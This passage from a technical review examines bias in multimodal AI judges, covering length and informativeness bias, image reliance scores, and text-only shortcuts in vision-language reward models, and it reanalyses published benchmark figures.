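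| Molmo-7B | 0.568 | 0.594 | +0.026 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.533 | 0.552 | +0.019 |

One explanation is that the two groups require different things of the judge. In a correctness pair, the judge has to find the fault in one answer, often by checking a claim against the image. In a preference pair, neither answer is more correct, so the choice is more likely to depend on qualities such as depth and detail, which a judge can often assess from the text alone. Judges that respond more to how full an answer is than to whether it is true would be expected to show this gap.

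One published preference pair contains two captions for a photograph of carrots, written in response to a request to be as descriptive as possible. The chosen caption has about 150 words and the rejected one about 100. The longer caption says more about the image and may deserve to win, but a judge with a length bias would also pick it.

Eight results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they might seem, because all the judges saw the same pairs. If the preference pairs happened to be easier, every judge would do better on them. If the pairs are treated as a random sample, the standard error of each difference is a little under three points. Only GPT-4o and the two Llama models have differences more than twice that size, and LLaVA's is smaller than one standard error.

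The groups may also differ in difficulty. A correctness pair can depend on one wrong detail in a long caption, while the better answer in a preference pair may be better throughout. Label errors could also produce the gap. Suppose a judge picks the truly better answer in 70% of pairs in both groups, but 15% of the correctness labels and 5% of the preference labels are wrong. Its measured accuracies would then be 64% and 68%, not far from GPT-4o's, even though it judged both groups equally well.

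### When the labels themselves reward length

Even a balanced or carefully matched set of pairs needs reliable labels. Yasunaga and colleagues added their instruction to treat major omissions as faults after a pilot study in which annotators often disagreed. This and other changes to the instructions raised the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%.

The instruction to look only for major faults is reasonable, but it may tilt the labels towards longer answers. A long caption with one small false detail may pass, while a short caption that leaves out an important object fails. The labels could instead favour shorter answers where long ones tend to contain serious errors. The paper gives no figures showing which effect is more common.

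It also means that an answer with no false statements can count as incorrect because it leaves out too much. Some pairs in the correctness group may therefore compare a complete answer with an incomplete one, and a judge that favours longer answers would tend to do well on those.

VL-RewardBench has a similar criterion. Its annotation guidelines for general and hallucination pairs list completeness alongside accuracy, clarity and relevance, and the judges receive the same four criteria. Its judging prompt has no instruction to disregard length. The prompt used for Multimodal RewardBench calls for depth and level of detail but includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict.

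People may also favour longer answers without any such instruction. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected human verdicts on 21,690 text-only comparisons in ten Indian languages and gave the same comparisons to GPT-4. Both the annotators and GPT-4 picked the longer answer more than half the time, the annotators slightly more often. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one in about 60% of cases. The tendency weakened above 100 words, which the researchers suggest may be because very long answers in these languages sometimes contain gibberish. The study did not hold quality constant, so people may have picked longer answers because those answers were better.

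*PRIMEAPE* (2026), another multilingual study of text judges, found that, on average, judges favour longer answers more than people do. The gap was 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama-3.3-70B, while two smaller models favoured longer answers about two points less than the annotators did. When annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Whether judges favour length more than people do therefore seems to depend on the judge, and perhaps on the language.

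If human annotators are the baseline and a judge favours longer answers as much as they do, the measured gap is zero, even though both may be overvaluing length. A shared preference for length can even raise the judge's benchmark score. If it led annotators to mislabel 10% of pairs, a perfect judge would score 90%, and a judge with the same preference could score higher.

Breaking down accuracy by answer length would help find such cases, but neither benchmark paper does so. Li and colleagues plot the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers but do not relate them to the judges' verdicts. Yasunaga and colleagues separate tasks with long answers from tasks with short ones, but they do not report how often a judge is right when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. GPT-4o's 69% accuracy on preference pairs could therefore be similar whether the chosen answer is longer or shorter,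 or it could average high accuracy when the chosen answer is longer and low accuracy when it is shorter.

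## Splitting the results by which answer is longer or more detailed

The simplest way to test for a length bias is to calculate a judge's accuracy twice, once for the pairs in which the answer labelled better is longer and once for the pairs in which it is shorter. A judge that favours long answers should do better on the first group. The method requires only a word count, so researchers can apply it to any benchmark of labelled pairs.

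### The formula for length bias

length bias = accuracy where the chosen answer is longer − accuracy where it is shorter

A judge that is right 80% of the time when the longer answer is correct and 60% of the time when the shorter answer is correct has a length bias of 20 percentage points. A negative value means that the judge is more accurate when the shorter answer is correct.

The idea goes back to *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023), a study of text-only judges. The researchers first had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model had written to three creative prompts. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer, and almost always did so when the difference in length was large. The longer answers might have been better, so the researchers then measured how often the judge agreed with human preferences in a dataset of conversations.

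Saito and colleagues took their formula from research on fairness in automated decisions, where "accuracy parity" means that a system is equally accurate for two groups of people. They replaced those groups with the two groups of pairs. Length, unlike race or gender, can be a legitimate reason for a preference, so they did not require a judge to pick long and short answers equally often. Their version subtracts error rates instead of accuracies, which gives the same number. The difference was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, or about 33 and 43 percentage points.

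This measure ignores how much the answers differ in length. A judge that favoured the longer answer when the lengths were close and the shorter one when they were far apart could have a measured length bias of zero. Saito and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting the judge's agreement with people against the difference in length.

Splitting the results this way can reveal a bias towards longer answers or towards shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five text-only reward models on school-level maths problems, using a prompt that made solutions at least two to three times longer. A DeBERTa model was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The other four were less accurate when the correct solution was the verbose one, by 7.5 to 25 points. They may penalise padding, or the rewriting may have made some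 correct solutions worse.

### From length to informativeness

Zou and colleagues apply the same subtraction to multimodal judges, once for length and once for informativeness. The second version has an extra step, since nobody can count informativeness the way they count words:

1. GPT-4o receives the question and both answers without the image, and marks the more informative answer. The prompt tells it to ignore correctness and doesn't allow ties.
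2. The researchers compare this mark with the human label. If people chose the less informative answer, the pair goes into the correctness-driven subset.
3. The judge under test compares the answers in every pair, this time with the image.

informativeness bias = accuracy where the chosen answer is more informative − accuracy where it is less informative

To check GPT-4o's informativeness marks, people judged 100 pairs from each benchmark under the same rubric. They agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs and 94% of the VL-RewardBench pairs, so the marks are not peculiar to GPT-4o. It is less clear that they measure only detail. The rubric covers depth and level of detail, but also helpfulness and relevance, which are closer to general quality. The prompt also lists conciseness, which can conflict with depth. In practice, the marks may be close to a judgment of which answer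 looks better to someone who can't see the image.

The table gives the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Accuracies are percentages and biases are percentage points.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Chosen answer more informative | Chosen answer less informative | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
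| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

GPT-4o picks the wrong answer in almost three-quarters of the correctness-driven subset. Gemini 2.5 Flash would look nearly unbiased in a test of length alone, but its accuracy halves when the better answer is the less informative one. Informativeness bias also exceeds length bias in nearly all of the source datasets, so a single type of task can't be responsible for the pattern.

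The two columns of biases are not fully comparable, however. The length split includes pairs whose answers differ by only a word or two. Length can hardly affect the verdict on these pairs, so they lower the measured length bias. GPT-4o's mark goes to whichever answer reads better overall, so it is likely to predict a judge's choice more closely than length does.

### How the mix of pairs affects accuracy

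Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two accuracies. If s is the share of pairs in the correctness-driven subset, then

overall accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy where the chosen answer is more informative + s × accuracy where it is less informative

In MLLM-as-a-Judge, s is 32%, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy is 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3, or about 66%. If s were 50%, the same two accuracies would give about 56%, close to what Zou and colleagues measured after they removed pairs to balance the benchmark.

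A rule that always picked the more informative answer would score 68%. The researchers don't report this figure, but it follows from the 32% share. The rule would beat all eight judges in the study, including GPT-4o and the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 67.6%.

The simple model from the first section helps explain why. If the quality margin d is the same in both groups and b is now a bonus for informativeness, GPT-4o's accuracies imply d + b = 1.05 and d − b = −0.63, so d = 0.21 and b = 0.84. With a quality margin that small and no bonus, a judge would be right only 58% of the time.

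A judge that is so bad at telling the answers apart gains by leaning on informativeness. Under the same assumptions, the bonus that maximises overall accuracy is

b = ln((1 − s) / s) / (2d)

which is about 1.8 here. Such a judge would score 98% where the chosen answer is more informative and 6% where it is less so, for an overall accuracy of just over 68%. Its informativeness bias would be 92 points, yet it would beat GPT-4o on the benchmark. The benchmark's mix of pairs thus rewards the bias, and reducing b without increasing d would lower the score.

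Signal detection theory makes the same distinction between sensitivity, the ability to tell two things apart, and bias, a tendency to favour one response. Cacioli (2026) used the theory in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* to study three language models' confidence in factual answers. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed both sensitivity and bias. A change to a judge could likewise affect both d and b, which is a reason to report both accuracies and not only the gap between them.

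Ordinary mistakes also contribute to the gap. Suppose a judge picks the more informative answer in a random 68% of pairs, as often as the annotators do. It will be right in 68% of the pairs where annotators preferred the more informative answer and 32% of the pairs where they preferred the less informative one, an informativeness bias of 36 points. Phi-4-multimodal resembles this judge. Its two accuracies imply that it picked the more informative answer in about 66% of pairs, slightly less often than people did, but its informativeness bias is 29.5 points. GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in about 82% of pairs.

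An alternative is to compare how often judges and people pick the longer or more informative answer. GPT-4o picks the more informative answer 14 points more often than people do, and Phi-4-multimodal picks it 2 points less often. *PRIMEAPE*, the multilingual study of text judges, makes a similar comparison for length and finds an average gap of 4.7 points, or 6.5 without three judges of low validity. Random errors can hide a real preference in this measure because they pull a judge's choices towards an even split.

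### What remains when the answers have equal length

More informative answers are usually longer, so length bias could explain some of the informativeness bias. To remove the effect of length, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating its content or making it wordier, without adding information. They then kept only pairs whose answers differed by no more than five words. The table shows informativeness bias in percentage points before and after these changes.

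| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, before | MLLM-as-a-Judge, after | VL-RewardBench, before | VL-RewardBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Between 61% and 83% of the bias remains after padding, so unequal length can't explain most of it. However, the padding itself may cause some of the remaining bias. The less informative answer is usually shorter, so it usually gets the filler, and a judge that reasonably dislikes repetition will rate it lower. This lowers accuracy where people chose the padded answer and raises it where they rejected it, and both changes widen the gap. The human labels also refer to the answers before padding.

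Zou and colleagues go further and call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias. Their test doesn't establish this, because it compares answers of equal length that differ in informativeness. Testing the claim would require comparing equally informative answers of different lengths to see whether length bias disappears.

The published figures allow a rough check. Let α be the share of pairs with a more informative chosen answer among those whose chosen answer is longer, and let β be the same share among those whose chosen answer is shorter. If judges respond to informativeness alone, then

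length bias = (α − β) × informativeness bias

α and β depend on the benchmark, not the judge, so dividing length bias by informativeness bias should give the same ratio for every judge. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the ratio is 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 for Llama, 0.55 for LLaVA-OneVision, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Phi-4-multimodal. The calculation assumes that, within each subset, a judge's accuracy does not otherwise vary with which answer is longer, which may be wrong. Still, the ratios differ so much that length probably has its own effect on at least some judges.

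### Whether difficulty explains the gap

Both formulas compare accuracies on different groups of pairs, and one group may be harder to judge. Fairness researchers call this problem infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give the example of a lender whose white and minority borrowers repay at different rates. The lender may be holding the groups to different standards, but the rates can also differ under a single standard if the groups have different distributions of risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) extends the point to error rates in general. Saito and colleagues borrowed their formula from fairness research, so the objection applies to it too.

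In the simple model described earlier, an unbiased judge can produce such a gap. With margins of 1.5 and 0.3, the judge's accuracies are 93% and 62%, and the 31-point difference is almost as large as GPT-4o's length bias.

Either group of real pairs could be harder. The less informative answer may win because of a detail that is easy to miss, or because the fuller answer is so wrong that people rejected it despite its extra information.

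However, difficulty alone can lower an unbiased judge's accuracy only to 50%, which it reaches when the margin shrinks to zero. All five judges in the first table score below 50% on the correctness-driven subset. The subset contains about 2,500 pairs, so the standard error is about one percentage point, and chance can't explain even the highest score, Gemini's 39.3%. Something must be drawing the judges towards the wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the implied bonus is at least 0.63, even if the margin on these pairs is zero.

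This argument applies only to informativeness. For length, Zou and colleagues report the difference between the two accuracies but not the accuracies themselves, so we can't tell whether a judge falls below 50% when the chosen answer is shorter. Unequal difficulty could still explain much of the measured length bias.

Two other causes can push accuracy below 50% without any preference for informativeness. One is wrong labels, which tend to make up a larger share of the smaller subset. For example, if annotators mislabel a random 10% of all pairs, about 23% of the labels in the correctness-driven subset will be wrong, compared with 4% in the other subset. A perfect judge would then score 77% and 96%, and appear to have an informativeness bias of 19 points.

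Wrong labels are unlikely to explain GPT-4o's result. Even if it guessed at random on every correctly labelled pair and picked the truly better answer in every mislabelled one, 47% of the labels in the subset would have to be wrong to bring its accuracy down to 26.3%. Under the same extreme assumption, only 21% would have to be wrong to explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's result. Zou and colleagues corrected labels before testing, which makes that many errors less likely, but they don't report how many they changed. One of their published corrections looks doubtful. The question is which way to push a red car to bring it nearer to a flag, and both answers recommend left. Annotators preferred the longer answer, but the researchers count that preference as an error because of what the longer answer says about the flag's position.

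The other possible cause is that the judge misreads the image in the same way as the model that wrote the wrong answer. It would then prefer that answer however little detail it contained. Zou and colleagues respond that the judges often give the right answer when asked directly. They show this with examples but give no rate. In one, the more detailed of two captions says that a cat is lying on a silver laptop, although the laptop is black. Phi-4-multimodal preferred this caption and criticised the other for leaving out the silver colour. When asked to describe the image, it wrote that the laptop was black.

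A second example is harder to interpret. The question is what is written at the top of the left page of a book. GPT-4o gives the correct title when asked directly. As a judge, it rejects the short answer that gives this title and, like the longer answer, places the title on the right page. The longer answer may have changed how GPT-4o read the image, in which case a preference for detail need not have played any part. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have already favored the longer answer and produced a reason to fit that choice.

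VL-RewardBench adds another reason for caution, as it kept many pairs because small models had misjudged them. If those models favoured informative answers, the benchmark would over-represent pairs on which other judges also favour them.

Better estimates would require knowing the margins, meaning how much better each chosen answer is than the rejected one. Simoiu and colleagues developed a test that estimates both the standard applied to each group and the distribution of risk. They used it on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality could make the simpler test misleading in practice. A similar test for judges would need a measure of the margins. MLLM-as-a-Judge contains human scores, but for different answers from the ones in its pairs.

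Another approach is to reverse which answer is longer within the same pair. *JudgmentBench* (2026) did this with human annotators, who judged pairs again after the researchers regenerated an output to make it longer than the better one. If only length has changed, the better output's advantage is Q + L before the reversal and Q − L afterwards, where L is the part associated with length and Q is the rest. The average of the two advantages gives Q, and half their difference gives L. Q and L correspond to d and b, but here each pair is compared with itself. The researchers warn that L is not pure length bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and regenerating it can change its quality in other ways.

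### GPT-4o's double role and the judging prompt

GPT-4o labels which answer is more informative and is also one of the judges. If its preferences are unusual, they will affect both its labels and its verdicts and inflate its measured bias. This can't be the main explanation for that bias, since LLaVA-1.6-34B has a slightly higher informativeness bias than GPT-4o on both benchmarks.

The agreement figures also give a rough lower bound on GPT-4o's bias. People disagreed with GPT-4o's mark in 9% of the sampled MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs. Suppose GPT-4o was wrong about informativeness in all of those pairs and, as a judge, always picked the answer it had marked. Reassigning these pairs in the way that lowers its bias most would still leave about 38 points. The sample had only 100 pairs, so the true disagreement rate could be somewhat higher, but the bias would remain large.

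A more serious objection is that the judges may be following their prompt, which asks for depth and detail as well as accuracy. Zou and colleagues reply that the human annotators received the same rubric and still chose the accurate answer. This shows that people can apply the criteria without preferring false detail, but the prompt may still affect the judges. People may assume that a false detail is worth nothing, while a judge may treat accuracy as one criterion among several.

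The reply also fits MLLM-as-a-Judge better than VL-RewardBench, whose annotation guidelines for general and hallucination pairs include completeness as a criterion but not depth or level of detail. Repeating the split with a prompt that required an answer to be accurate to win would show how much of the bias comes from the instructions. If the bias persisted, the rubric would no longer explain it well.

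### Using only pairs that people rated equal

The difficulty objection largely doesn't apply to pairs that people rated as ties, since neither answer is the correct choice. For these pairs, the researcher only has to count how often the judge picks the longer answer.

This count is hard to interpret without human ratings. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes earlier work that compared several sampled answers and found a statistical tendency to prefer longer ones, but notes that it is hard to ensure the answers are equally good. If human raters judge two answers to be tied, that is some evidence that they are equally good.

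For the test of speech judges mentioned in the first section, *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) converted text conversations with existing human preferences into audio. It used the pairs that people had rated as ties and in which one response's transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other's. Every model significantly preferred the longer response (p < 0.01), even though the judging prompt told the models not to let length influence them. The prompt also told them to declare ties sparingly, which pushed them to choose a winner but gave them no reason to choose the longer response.

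A small bias also affects ties the most. In the simple model, a length bonus of 0.3 makes a judge pick the longer answer in 62% of exact ties. With a quality margin of 2, the same judge picks the better answer 96% of the time when it is shorter and 99% when it is longer. Manakul and colleagues found that ties made up only about 20% of their data and that GPT-4o's ranking of whole systems still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. They add that the length bias didn't favour particular systems. If one system wrote longer answers than the others, the same bias could distort its rank.

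Other weak influences, such as the order of the answers, also grow in close comparisons. When the same researchers tested GPT-4o on recordings with human quality ratings, it was more likely to favour an answer because of its position when the two ratings were closer. A test on ties should therefore present every pair in both orders.

However, people may call a tie whenever the difference in quality is small, and the longer answer may be slightly better on average among those ties. In the simple model, with an average advantage of 0.1 for the longer answer, an unbiased judge would pick it 54% of the time. That could explain a weak preference but hardly the 68.7% in *PRIMEAPE*, which would require an advantage of about 0.49. The 68.7% leaves out pairs that the judge also called ties, so it overstates how often length changes a verdict.

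A multimodal version could use existing data. Chen and colleagues allowed ties in their pair comparisons, and GPT-4V called ties about as often as the annotators did. Researchers could give the human ties to current judges, require a choice, and count how often each judge picks the longer answer. They could also count how often each judge picks the answer that GPT-4o marked as more informative. Ties between two equally wrong answers need separate treatment, because a long wrong answer usually contains more false claims than a short one, so a careful judge would have reason to prefer the short one.

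## Taking the image away to see what the judge relies on

A judge that prefers a detailed but false answer may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly and given it too little weight. Improving the judge's vision would reduce misreadings, but the judge could still prefer a more detailed answer that contradicts the image.

Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. Suppose the text in a set of pairs favours the wrong answer, and one visual detail determines which answer is right. A judge that identifies the detail correctly 90% of the time, but follows it over the text in only 10% of those cases, will choose correctly in 9% of the pairs. A judge that identifies the detail correctly only 9% of the time, but always follows it when it does, will have the same accuracy.

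Researchers have tried removing the image, asking the judge about it directly, and sorting the judge's errors by type. Some have also replaced the image with a written description. The two explanations predict different results for most of these tests, but not for removal:

| Test | If the judge misreads images | If the judge gives images little weight |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Accuracy falls little | Accuracy falls little |
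| Replace the image with an accurate description | Accuracy rises | Accuracy changes little |
| Ask about the decisive detail directly | The judge is usually wrong | The judge is usually right |
| Sort the errors by type | Errors cluster where details are hard to see | Errors cluster where the wrong answer reads better |

### Accuracy with and without the image

Zou and colleagues gave judges the same questions and answers twice, once with the image and once without it, and took the difference:

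image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

The table shows accuracies in percent, rounded to one decimal place, and scores in percentage points.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | Score | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 0.99 | 61.1 | 57.9 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 1.98 | 56.3 | 53.7 | 2.54 |
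| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.82 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 2.89 | 44.8 | 42.6 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | −1.01 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | −0.13 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 1.88 |

No judge gains more than about four points from the image, and two LLaVA models do slightly worse with it on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The researchers also split that benchmark by source dataset for three of the judges and found that the image made little difference in most datasets and lowered accuracy in some. They conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images".

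Some of these scores are too small to distinguish from zero. If seeing the image changes a verdict from wrong to right or from right to wrong in 20% of pairs, the standard error of the score is about 0.5 points on the 7,756 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1.3 points on the 1,247 from VL-RewardBench. LLaVA-OneVision's −0.13 could easily be due to chance, while most of the scores above two points probably reflect a real but small gain.

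A small score doesn't mean that the image leaves the verdicts alone, because gains and losses cancel:

image reliance score = share of pairs the image corrects − share of pairs it spoils

If adding the image corrects 15% of verdicts and spoils 14%, the score is one point, although 29% of the verdicts changed. Reporting both shares would show this. It would also help to know how many verdicts change when the judge repeats the comparison with the same input. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4V six times on the same pairs, it gave the same verdict in more than half of the runs for only 67.5% of pairs, so some verdicts would change even if the image had no effect.

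Splitting the results by informativeness gives a clearer sign that the image matters. For every judge and on both benchmarks, Zou and colleagues found a higher image reliance score in the correctness-driven subset, where the chosen answer is the less informative one. They also found that informativeness bias, the accuracy gap between the two groups of pairs, was larger without the image, by up to 18.6 points. They treat these as two findings that support each other, but one follows from the other by arithmetic:

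bias without image − bias with image = score in the correctness-driven subset − score in the other pairs

The equation also shows that a small overall score can hide larger effects that partly cancel out. A hypothetical judge might have an overall score of one point on a benchmark where the correctness-driven subset makes up 32% of pairs, and a bias that is 18.6 points larger without the image. The image would then raise its accuracy by 13.6 points in that subset and lower it by 5 points elsewhere. The image clearly affects this judge, since seeing it makes the judge less inclined to pick the more informative answer.

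Even this pattern could arise without the judge learning anything from the picture. Suppose a judge without the image is right in 20% of the correctness-driven subset and 90% of the other pairs. If the image only confused the judge, replacing a tenth of its verdicts with coin flips, the accuracies would become 23% and 86%. The score would be higher in the correctness-driven subset because accuracy there started below 50%. However, overall accuracy would fall by almost two points, whereas ten of the twelve scores in the table are positive. The image therefore seems to give most judges some usable information. Showing the judge an unrelated photograph would be a good check, because it would add the same distraction without the relevant facts.

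### Replacing the image with a description

Chen and colleagues had already tested judges without images in 2024, on a 10% sample of MLLM-as-a-Judge. They also tried replacing the image with a written description. In principle, if an accurate description states the true fact and the judge still picks the false answer, misreading the image can't be the reason.

The next table gives each judge's correlation with human scores and accuracy on pairs without ties, in percent. The last three judges take only text. The results with images come from the whole benchmark and the others from the sample, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

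| Judge | Scores, no image | Scores, description | Scores, image | Pairs, no image | Pairs, description | Pairs, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 | 0.490 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 | 0.304 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 | n/a | 64.4 | 59.1 | n/a |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.151 | 0.054 | n/a | 73.1 | 54.3 | n/a |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.126 | 0.060 | n/a | 53.7 | 55.0 | n/a |

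The correlations of all three text-only models fell when they received a description of the image, and two of the three also became less accurate on pairs. Chen and colleagues write that descriptions significantly improve the judgments of text-only models, but the correlation they cite, 0.435, is GPT-4V's. It isn't clear how good the descriptions were or which model wrote them. Chen and colleagues name GPT-4V as the writer in one part of the paper and the text-only models, which could not have seen the images, in another.

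GPT-4V's 9.5-point gain in pair accuracy without the image, measured with ties excluded, is probably an artefact. GPT-4V returned a verdict on only 355 of the 425 pairs when it had neither image nor description. When ties counted, its accuracy was lower without the image (49.1%) than with it (63.6%). Both results could be true if GPT-4V called more ties when it couldn't see the image and the figure without ties leaves those pairs out, since that figure would then cover mostly easy pairs.

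The scores are easier to interpret. GPT-4V's correlation with human scores was 0.490 with the image and 0.299 without it, and the standard error of the lower figure is about 0.04. Although the samples differed, this gap suggests that the image mattered considerably when GPT-4V scored single answers. A small image reliance score on pairs may therefore not mean that a judge relies little on the image when scoring. With a description in place of the image, the correlation rose to 0.435, so text could replace much of what GPT-4V got from the image. Gemini gained almost nothing from the descriptions.

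### When the text alone reveals the label

A judge may also gain little from the image because it can identify the chosen answer from the text alone. If it is right on 98% of pairs without the image, adding the image can raise its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

This can't fully explain the small scores that Zou and colleagues found. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, always picking the more informative answer would be right in 68% of pairs, so the text reveals a good deal about which answer is better. But GPT-4o misjudged 34.5% of pairs without the image, and adding the image achieved only about 3% of the possible improvement. On VL-RewardBench, it achieved about 8%. The true room for improvement is somewhat smaller, since some labels may still be wrong and some pairs differ in depth but not in correctness.

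Reward models trained on human or AI preferences can judge answers almost entirely from the text. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three public datasets of answers to questions about images. They started from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and replaced its text output with a component that gives each answer a numerical score. They then trained the models to score the chosen answer above the rejected one.

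GPT-4V supplied the preferences in VLFeedback, and people corrected faulty model answers to make RLHF-V. POVID's rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted. For each dataset, the researchers held out test pairs whose images did not appear in training. They then removed the images during testing only, or during both training and testing. Accuracies are in percent.

| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
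|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| In training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Never | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

On POVID, a model that never saw an image was almost as accurate as one that always did. The model trained with images has an image reliance score of 1.2 points on POVID, close to GPT-4o's score on MLLM-as-a-Judge, but for a different reason. Nearly every POVID pair can be judged from the text alone, whereas GPT-4o without the image still makes many mistakes on MLLM-as-a-Judge that the image could correct.

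Length explains only part of this. The chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID training pairs, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V, so a model could learn to favour short answers from POVID and long answers from the other two. But when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. In POVID, the inserted errors often come with descriptive details that the question didn't ask for, and a model can learn to reject such details without checking whether they are true.

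These shortcuts stop working on other data. Average accuracy was 91.4% when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset and 68.1% when they came from different ones. The model trained on POVID judged every POVID test pair correctly but scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly below chance.

To see how much the multimodal models depended on text, the researchers trained a text-only model on the same pairs. They then split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only model judged correctly and pairs that it got wrong. The multimodal model was more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right, by 14.2 to 57.5 points (39.5 on average). Some of this gap would exist even if the multimodal model did not rely on text, because both models tend to fail on difficult or mislabelled pairs. Comparing two separately trained multimodal models would show how large that part is.

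Their remedy gives more weight in training to pairs that the text can't settle. A text-only model trains alongside the multimodal one, and each pair receives the weight

weight = L_text / (L_image + L_text)

Here L_text and L_image are the losses of the text-only model and the multimodal model on that pair. A loss is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. The weight is 0.25 if L_text is 0.1 and L_image is 0.3, and 0.75 if they are 1.5 and 0.5. The text-only model isn't needed after training, so it adds no compute when the finished reward model runs.

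Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also improved answer selection. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Choosing the best of 64 answers with the ordinary RLHF-V reward model lowered the score to 39.9, while choosing with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. But GPT-4o graded these answers, so its own preference for informative answers may have affected the results.

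This experiment gives some support to the idea that models can read the image but give it little weight, because the component that encodes the image was frozen during training and reweighting could not have improved it. But the reweighted model may only have dropped misleading text patterns, without using the image any more than before. Repeating the no-image test on the reweighted model would show whether it did. Weak vision probably also contributes, since dividing images into more pieces, which preserves finer detail, generally helped the POVID and RLHF-V models on unfamiliar data. However, going from 6 pieces to 12 hardly reduced their dependence on text.

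### Asking the judge about the image

Asking the model a question directly, without showing it candidate answers, tests what it can read from the image. The earlier examples of the park name, the book title and the laptop's colour show that a judge can answer correctly and then choose the candidate that contradicts its own answer. Zou and colleagues don't count how often this happens.

The examples also vary in strength. In one, the task is to write a question about a photograph of a motorcyclist whose answer is "cigarette". The rejected response places the cigarette in the rider's right hand, and the chosen one places it in his mouth. When Llama-3.2-90B did the task itself, it wrote a question about what the rider was holding in his mouth. The researchers take this as evidence that it had seen where the cigarette was, but a model could write the same question from the word "cigarette" alone.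 The judge's verdict is also unclear, because its reasoning favours the response about the hand, as the researchers' caption says, but the printed verdict is for the response about the mouth.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how common the contradiction might be. GPT-4o first answered each question, then judged the pair with its own answer as a reference. Its accuracy on the correctness-driven subset of MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 26.3% to 31.8%. If GPT-4o could usually read the decisive fact and had merely failed to use it, the improvement might have been bigger. But its own answer may not have mentioned that fact, particularly when the question asked for a general description, and the judge may also have failed to use the reference.

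A proper count would start from the pairs that the judge gets wrong. For each pair, a person would identify the detail that makes the rejected answer false and write a neutral question about it, such as "What colour is the laptop?" The result would be the share of these questions that the judge answers correctly. If the questions are yes-or-no, this share must be corrected for guessing. For example, a judge that guesses whenever it can't read the detail, and is right 70% of the time, can read the detail in only 40% of cases.

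The judge should also answer the same questions with both candidate answers in view. If its accuracy often drops when the answers are visible, the false answer is changing how the model reads the image, as may have happened in the book example. This problem differs from generally poor vision and from giving too little weight to a fact the model read correctly. Asking the questions only in isolation would not reveal it.

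### Sorting the errors by type

Li and colleagues approached the question through the types of error in VL-RewardBench. Annotators labelled the error in 895 general and hallucination pairs. The error concerns whether an object is present in 531 pairs, recognition of things such as text, positions or scenes in 184, visual attributes in 69, counting in 60, and something else in 51. The 318 reasoning pairs are a separate category.

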